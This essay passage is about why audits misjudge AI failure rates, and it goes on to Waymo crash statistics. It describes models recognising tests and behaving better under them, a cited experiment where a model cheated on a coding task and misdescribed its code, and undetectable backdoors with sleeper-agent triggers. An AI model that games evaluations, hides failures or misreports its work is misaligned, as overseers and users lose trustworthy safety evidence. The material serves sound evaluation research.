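An auditor who tests the right version can still get the wrong failure rate if the system recognises the test. Suppose the chat assistant fails once in ten million requests when it recognises a test and once in 1,000 in ordinary use. An auditor whose tests are all recognisable will probably see no failures, even in a million tests.

| Number of tests | Chance of a clean run | 95% upper bound after a clean run | Compared with the true rate in use |
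|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 3 in 1,000 | 3 times too high |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 3 in 10,000 | 3 times too low |
| 100,000 | 99% | 3 in 100,000 | 33 times too low |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 in a million | 333 times too low |

The bound from 1,000 tests is above the true failure rate only because it is so loose. More tests make the auditor more certain about the failure rate under test, but the assistant still fails a million times a day in use.

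In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would have shown the same low emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

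Recognition is often partial. Suppose the assistant never fails when it takes a request for a test, and fails at rate $f$ when it takes a request for real use. If it recognises a share $s$ of the tests and mistakes a share $r$ of real requests for tests, the two failure rates are

$$\text{under test: } (1-s)f \qquad\qquad \text{in use: } (1-r)f$$

If the assistant recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate in use is 9.5 times its rate under test. A clean run of 10,000 tests then provides only as much evidence as about 1,000 tests it couldn't tell from real requests, and the upper bound on its failure rate in use is nearly 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If it recognises 99.99% of tests, only about one of the 10,000 is informative. In the replay study, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every standard test when asked, but a model with that ability may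 not notice a test unprompted, and may not behave differently if it does.

### How recognising a test changes behaviour

By 2025, researchers had shown that models could often tell tests from real use. The Decoder describes a study in which Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests, and asked which were which. Later that year, Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

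*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave two Claude models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Some prompts began with a sentence labelling the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This label lowered the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. An auditor whose test resembled the labelled version would have concluded that Fable 5.2 cheated about an eighth as often as Fable 5.1, when without the label it cheated about three-fifths as often.

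The result comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a second observation also supports it. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the researchers' other traps, yet it did cheat on a public benchmark task that contained a real flaw. It may have learned to avoid things that look like traps without becoming more honest in general. When it cheated, it sometimes misdescribed its own code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct flags for false alarms.

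OpenAI has found the opposite effect. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use, looking at cases where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

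They then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test substantially changed its success rate in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the other. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, an article by a consultant, identifies GPT-6.1 Sol as a model in this experiment and reports that stating the purpose could move a score by 74 percentage points.

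A model could score lower because it guesses wrongly what a test measures. For example, an agent that takes a "permission denied" message for a test of persistence might look for a way around it when the testers wanted it to stop. The experiment shows that such beliefs can change test results, but they may not explain the whole gap between tests and real use, because the real decisions may also have been easier or the warnings clearer. Either way, auditors can't assume that a model always behaves at its best under test, so they can't treat its measured failure rate as a lower limit. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly.

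### One strategy behind all the answers

A model that recognises tests can also make different kinds of evidence redundant. Suppose an unsafe model decides once, at the start of an audit, whether to hide its failures throughout. If it hides them with probability $h$ and otherwise fails at rate $p$ per test, and a safe model always passes, the likelihood ratio of a clean run of $n$ tests is

$$\Lambda_0 = h + (1-h)(1-p)^n$$

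The second term shrinks towards zero as the auditor adds tests, but the first stays the same, so the ratio never falls below $h$. This limits how far a clean audit can lower the probability that the model is unsafe.

| Chance that an unsafe model hides its failures throughout | Lowest possible likelihood ratio | Lowest that a 50% belief can fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 9% |
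| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 47% |

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is unsafe, and that an unsafe model would fail 1% of tests if it weren't hiding its failures. If the auditor could rule out hiding, 1,000 clean tests would lower the 50% to 0.004%. If an unsafe model has an even chance of hiding all its failures, the same tests would lower it only to 33%, and another million clean tests would leave it there.

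Kaur makes the general argument with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the model's safety affects the test results only through its strategy under test, the results can't contain more information about its safety than the strategy does. An auditor therefore can't count benchmarks, interviews and red teaming as three separate sources of evidence if one strategy produced all the answers. This limit disappears if the model decides how to behave afresh at each request and sometimes fails to notice a test, since more tests then give it more chances to miss one. The limit also doesn't apply to evidence from outside the tests, such as records of how the model behaved in real use.

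### Triggers that no test can find

A system can also pass every test without recognising any of them, if it misbehaves only on a secret input. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. With a secret key, the builder can slightly alter almost any input so that the classifier gives the answer the builder wants. Without the key, a tester who can only send inputs and observe outputs, using a realistic amount of computing power, cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

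A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The altered classifier checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the classifier gives the builder's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. If a random input has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of passing the check, an auditor who tested a billion random inputs a day for a million years would have about a one in $10^{21}$ chance of triggering the backdoor.

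The upper bound on ordinary failures is still correct for such a system, because ordinary users won't trigger the backdoor either. The danger comes from the builder and anyone who obtains the key. The theorem proves that undetectable backdoors are possible, but it doesn't show how many systems, if any, contain one. Auditors can reasonably set the problem aside if they trust the builder not to plant a backdoor, but a customer who buys a model from an untrusted supplier has to take it into account.

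A trigger can escape an audit even if it doesn't use cryptography. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have missed this behaviour, and standard safety training did not reliably remove it. An auditor who thought of changing the year could have found this trigger, but could not have guessed a cryptographic signature.

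Examining a model's internals doesn't always reveal a backdoor either. For certain training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who can inspect the entire finished model. A developer could reword every request before it reaches the model, which would destroy a trigger that relies on an exact signature, even if nobody had detected it. But a builder who expected this could choose a trigger that survives rewording, such as a topic. Controlling who trains the model and on what data protects against backdoors more directly.

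### Audits without a fixed plan

Human auditors create a statistical problem when they use the results so far to decide whether to keep testing. An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tests doesn't depend on the results. An auditor who checks for significance at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first positive result, has about a 19% chance of a false alarm. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

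Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let auditors choose their tests and stop whenever they like. Their method treats the audit as a series of bets against a claim about the system. Suppose the claim is that the chat assistant answers acceptably at least 90% of the time in every group of requests that makes up at least 5% of traffic. The auditor starts with $1. Before each test, the auditor chooses a group, draws a request from it at random, and bets that the true rate there is only 70%. Each answer then multiplies the stake by its probability under the auditor's bet, divided by its probability under the claim:

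$$\text{good answer: } \frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx 0.78 \qquad\qquad \text{bad answer: } \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 3$$

If the assistant answers acceptably 90% of the time, the average factor is 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3, which is 1 after rounding, so the auditor gains nothing on average. If the assistant does better, the auditor loses money on average. Ville's inequality implies that, if the claim is true, the stake has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, whatever groups the auditor chooses and whenever the auditor stops.

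| Test | Group chosen | Answer | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programming | Good | $0.78 |
| 2 | Medicine | Bad | $2.33 |
| 3 | Medicine | Bad | $7.00 |
| 4 | Medicine | Good | $5.44 |
| 5 | Medicine | Bad | $16.33 |
| 6 | Law | Good | $12.70 |
| 7 | Medicine | Bad | $38.11 |

The auditor can stop after the seventh test and reject the claim at the 5% level. The rejection is valid even though the auditor returned to medicine because of the earlier failures and would have carried on if the seventh answer had been good. A stricter claim can be rejected even sooner. If the claim is that 99.9% of answers are good and the auditor bets on 90%, a bad answer multiplies the stake by 100, so one bad answer in the first 16 tests is enough to reject it.

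The audit shows that at least one large group falls short, but it doesn't estimate the assistant's overall failure rate. It also excludes much of what red teamers do, because the auditor has to draw each request at random from the chosen group. A prompt that an expert wrote to cause a failure is not a random draw from 5% of traffic, and an auditor could win every bet with such prompts even if the claim were true. If a fault affects only one request in 100,000, the affected requests are too few to count as a group.

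Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues set up a second bet, against the auditor's claim that it can find a weak group within $m$ tests. They prove that no valid procedure can use the results to declare a pass before those $m$ tests are finished, because the auditor might still be learning where to look. After that, the auditor needs more good answers, and about 40 in a row are enough with a 90% threshold and a bet on 97%.

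Even then, the system has passed only that auditor's search. The result doesn't show that every large group meets the threshold unless the auditor would eventually find any weak group that exists. In simulations with a planted weakness, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often passed the faulty system, while one who already knew where the weakness was could reject it after 15 to 25 tests.

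Zhou and colleagues also tried the method on a system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor with no access to the category labels learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate. The researchers leave tests with human auditors to future work.

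### Realistic and unannounced tests

An auditor can test the version that people use by opening ordinary accounts and sending requests through the app without telling the company. This also makes it harder for the company to treat the auditor's requests differently, as Volkswagen did with official emissions tests. But the model can still recognise a test from the content of the request.

More realistic requests make tests harder to recognise, and replayed conversations are hard for models to tell from live ones. Tests of agents are harder to disguise. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent tool responses or data can reveal a test. The most serious behaviours are the hardest to test realistically, because real traffic contains few opportunities for a model to, say, disable its own monitoring. Testers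 have to invent such an opportunity, which may look artificial, or provide a real one, which may be dangerous.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing with monitoring of models during training and internal use. Monitoring covers behaviour outside tests, but internal use may differ from public use, and a monitor can miss behaviour it wasn't built to recognise.

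### Access to reasoning and internals

Auditors who can read a model's written reasoning can look for signs that it suspects a test. Forkast reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found such signs in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo warned that the drop was ambiguous, because the newer model may have recognised fewer tests or may have stopped writing its suspicions down. An auditor who discards the samples in which a model mentions a test could therefore keep others in which it recognised the test without saying so.

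Access to a model's internal activity could help an auditor tell whether it behaves well in general or only when it recognises a test. The auditor could look for a pattern of activity that accompanies recognised tests, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Worse behaviour would suggest that the ordinary test results were too favourable, but suppression can also impair the model in unrelated ways, so the auditor has to compare it with equally strong changes to activity that has nothing to do with tests. If the model behaves the same, either it wasn't adjusting its behaviour for tests or the auditor suppressed the wrong pattern.

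Evaluators still need judgement when they can read a model's reasoning. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without its usual safeguards, but found that its measurement of the model's ability on software tasks still depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

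### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for its safety claims. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced closer arrangements with evaluators in 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* said that six METR staff had received access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

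Where the agreed scope allows, assessors with this kind of access could check which version the public receives, compare test results with records of real use, and ask who supplied the training data. These checks would help test three of the four assumptions. They wouldn't rule out a well-hidden trigger or strengthen a weak search for failures. Readers outside the company can't repeat the work, so they also have to trust the assessors.

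A favourable report is weaker evidence of safety when the company, rather than the assessor, decides whether to publish. Suppose that an assessment clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reader who initially gives a model a 50% chance of being unsafe should lower that to 18% after a favourable report. If the company hires three independent assessors and can suppress unfavourable reports, it will have at least one favourable report to publish for 49% of unsafe models and nearly all safe ones. A reader who knows only that a favourable report exists should then lower the probability to 33%.

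Redactions can have a similar effect if they remove unfavourable findings. Assessors can limit this by telling readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

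## Crash records of self-driving cars

Records of real use avoid several problems with tests, because the inputs are those people really send and the system has no test to recognise. Self-driving cars have the fullest public records of this kind. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report their cars' crashes, and police data show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

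### How many miles a demonstration would take

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. US crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. For a clean run, the calculation is the rule of three, with each mile as a trial:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

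A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

A clean run of this length shows only that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose they really reduce the human rate $H$ by a share $A$. To have an 80% chance of showing an improvement with 95% confidence, they need about

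$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2}\cdot\frac{6.2}{H}$$

miles. For a 20% reduction in deaths, that is 11 billion miles, and for a 5% reduction it is 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles.

| What the cars have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, after a clean run | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
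| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show the cars were safe through test-driving alone before putting them on sale. They also warned that the benchmark, the death rate for human drivers, changes over time, since it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

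The calculation still holds, but fleets are now much larger. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and predicted that widespread deployment would be "the true test". Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The improvement also seems much larger than 20%, and the factor $(1-A)/A^2$ is 64 times smaller for an 80% reduction than for a 20% reduction.

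### What Waymo's cars have done so far

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers, compared Waymo with human drivers on three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. They took the human rates from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas and kinds of road. Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag crashes (76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

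Waymo (2026) then reported on more than 220 million miles up to the end of March 2026. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 94% less frequent than in the human benchmark, and airbag crashes and injury crashes were each 82% less frequent. The company's next update, to the end of June, gives almost the same percentages. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for errors in the human benchmark.

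| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These figures include crashes that other drivers caused. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Waymo's advantage is smaller for these, at 48%, than for any other type of crash between moving vehicles.

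The strongest outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

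### Why deaths take longer to test

On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about three airbag crashes every 1.9 million miles and three crashes with a serious injury or death every 14 million miles. Driving either distance without a crash of the corresponding type would be enough to show a lower rate. More frequent crashes can be compared over fewer miles, which is why *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) could look for moderate to large differences in minor collisions after 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board.

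Fatal crashes are far rarer. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is twice RAND's figure, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers would have three fatal crashes in about 136 million miles, on average. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have had only about one on average over the same mileage, with a 33% chance of having none.

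Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo does not publish its own count, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has classified can have been fatal. News outlets reported two fatal crashes involving stopped Waymo cars in 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, Arizona. If Waymo's cars were as likely as human drivers to be in a fatal crash, there would be a 6% chance of two or fewer such crashes over this distance and a 15% chance of three or fewer. This is some evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but not enough to establish it.

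The missing result can be inferred from the 95% reduction in serious crashes only if the same share of serious crashes are fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. By these benchmarks, about one in ten of the human drivers' serious crashes would be fatal. If the two crashes in 2025 are among Waymo's three serious crashes, its fatal share is two in three. Three crashes are too few to estimate a share, but a car that avoids most of its own mistakes could well be left mainly with collisions it can't prevent, such as a speeding driver hitting it at a red light.

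Waymo also points to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of fatal crash, but it can't show whether the software causes new kinds.

### Matching the roads and the reports

A robotaxi company chooses where its cars drive, so a fair comparison with human drivers needs crash data from similar roads. Waymo leaves out freeways and weights the human crash rates by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from location, since Waymo gives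 more weight to the dense districts where it drives most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

The two studies also count Waymo's own crashes differently. They report almost identical overall reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but their figures for San Francisco differ more, at 90% and 76%.

Neither study could adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by the hour for these areas. Speed is another possible mismatch. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Without mileage by speed limit, we can't tell how much of this difference is due to Waymo driving on easier roads.

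Crash reporting differs between self-driving cars and human drivers even more than the roads do. For most of the period, self-driving car companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Human drivers fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that cause injuries. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to correct for this. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for airbag crashes, but that rate would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference between Waymo and human drivers.

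Teoh and colleagues instead read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies. These answers are judgements, but the crash reports give them some support. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no.

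Many robotaxis also have no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are similar, which suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

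### A fleet that keeps changing

Waymo's total combines driving by many versions of its software and hardware, in a growing number of places. More than a third of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026. The company argues that recent driving dominates the total, that smaller groups would give less precise results, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of automatic braking. Combining the versions is reasonable for estimating Waymo's effect on road safety so far, but a passenger wants to know how safe the current version is.

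The time needed to show that a new version is still safer than human drivers depends on the type of crash. Waymo drives about four million miles a week. Over eight million miles, or two weeks of driving, human drivers would have about 13 airbag crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, would have two or three. That difference is normally enough to show that the new version is still better than people at avoiding such crashes. For fatal crashes, it would take 34 weeks even if none occurred. If the company makes an important change more often than every 34 weeks, no version will drive enough miles to show this for fatal crashes, and the evidence for each one has to come from earlier versions, simulation and other sources. Conservative Bayesian inference is one way of combining this evidence.

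The same problem arises in new places. Over 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo's rate of airbag crashes was 92% below the human rate, which is some evidence that its performance carries over to another city. But Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for future locations or other companies. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Cruise's driverless cars had a higher crash rate than Waymo's. Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, which doesn't show how often any of them crash.

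Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistake together. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle, and Waymo recalled the software. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into the same freeway construction closure on 5 November 2026.

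The confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, but this kind of clustering barely changes them. Even if Waymo's 80 airbag crashes had all come in pairs, the interval would widen only from 77–85% to 75–87%. Clustering matters more for serious crashes because there are so few of them. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes how a speeding car in Phoenix hit one stopped Waymo in November 2026 and pushed it into another. One person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts each of its vehicles in a collision separately, so this one crash could raise its total of serious crashes from three to five.

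The greater danger from shared software is that a future update can make every car in a fleet drive worse at once, however good the fleet's record was before it. A thousand human drivers won't all become worse overnight.

### Faults that the averages missed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department blamed repeated incursions into construction zones, despite earlier corrective action. One car had also tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site, and it stopped using freeways in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California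 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had halted freeway rides in California for the second time that year.

The published crash rates could not have revealed this fault. They cover only surface streets, and a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone does not add to them. The cars that drove past stopped school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025, did not add to them either. Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so much lower than people's if its cars couldn't handle the challenging situations people face. This argument is good for situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but weak for rare ones, because they hardly affect the average.

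Koopman objects to relying on the average at all. A fleet could crash less overall and still shift risk onto particular people, such as children or pedestrians, or drive in ways that we would call negligent in a person. Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. Nobody has enough data to make the same comparison for children getting off school buses.

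Street-safety advocates complain that beating human drivers is too low a standard. Streetsblog (2026) welcomed the IIHS result but called the bar that Waymo had cleared "way too low". Teoh and colleagues likewise say that beating human drivers doesn't make a fleet safe, since the human average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars and 92% fewer than all drivers. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the chief executive of GHSA, the association of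 state highway safety offices, makes the opposite complaint to the advocates', that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record.

Before each release, Waymo decides whether its cars are safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. It uses crash data afterwards to check that this process works, and doesn't claim that the data settle that question.

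Better reporting would make such checks easier. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the IIHS wants regulators to make every company disclose its mileage, and that Waymo also supports better reporting. Teoh and colleagues admit that reading each crash description by hand will soon be impractical.

### What other AI systems lack

The developer of the chat assistant can count requests as easily as Waymo counts miles, but has much less to compare the assistant's safety record with. Nobody knows how often a friend, a pharmacist or a web search gives dangerous advice about mixing household chemicals. Harm is also harder to see. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and usually a report, while someone who follows bad medical advice may fall ill at home without connecting the illness to the assistant. A low number of reported injuries could therefore mean either that the assistant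 is safe or that the harm it caused went unnoticed.

Robotaxis also face few deliberate attacks. Other road users are sometimes reckless, but they seldom study a robotaxi to learn how to make it crash, whereas attackers do study chat assistants to learn how to make them misbehave. Systems that carry out rare and dangerous tasks may have hardly any record of real use before their first serious accident.

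Developers can still borrow the idea of an intermediate outcome. Airbag deployments are serious, hard to dispute and common enough to compare within weeks. For an AI agent that manages people's files, the equivalent might be an unrequested deletion that can't be undone. The developer would have to record every such deletion, measure how often human assistants make the same mistake, and check whether versions that make it less often also cause fewer of the disasters too rare to count.
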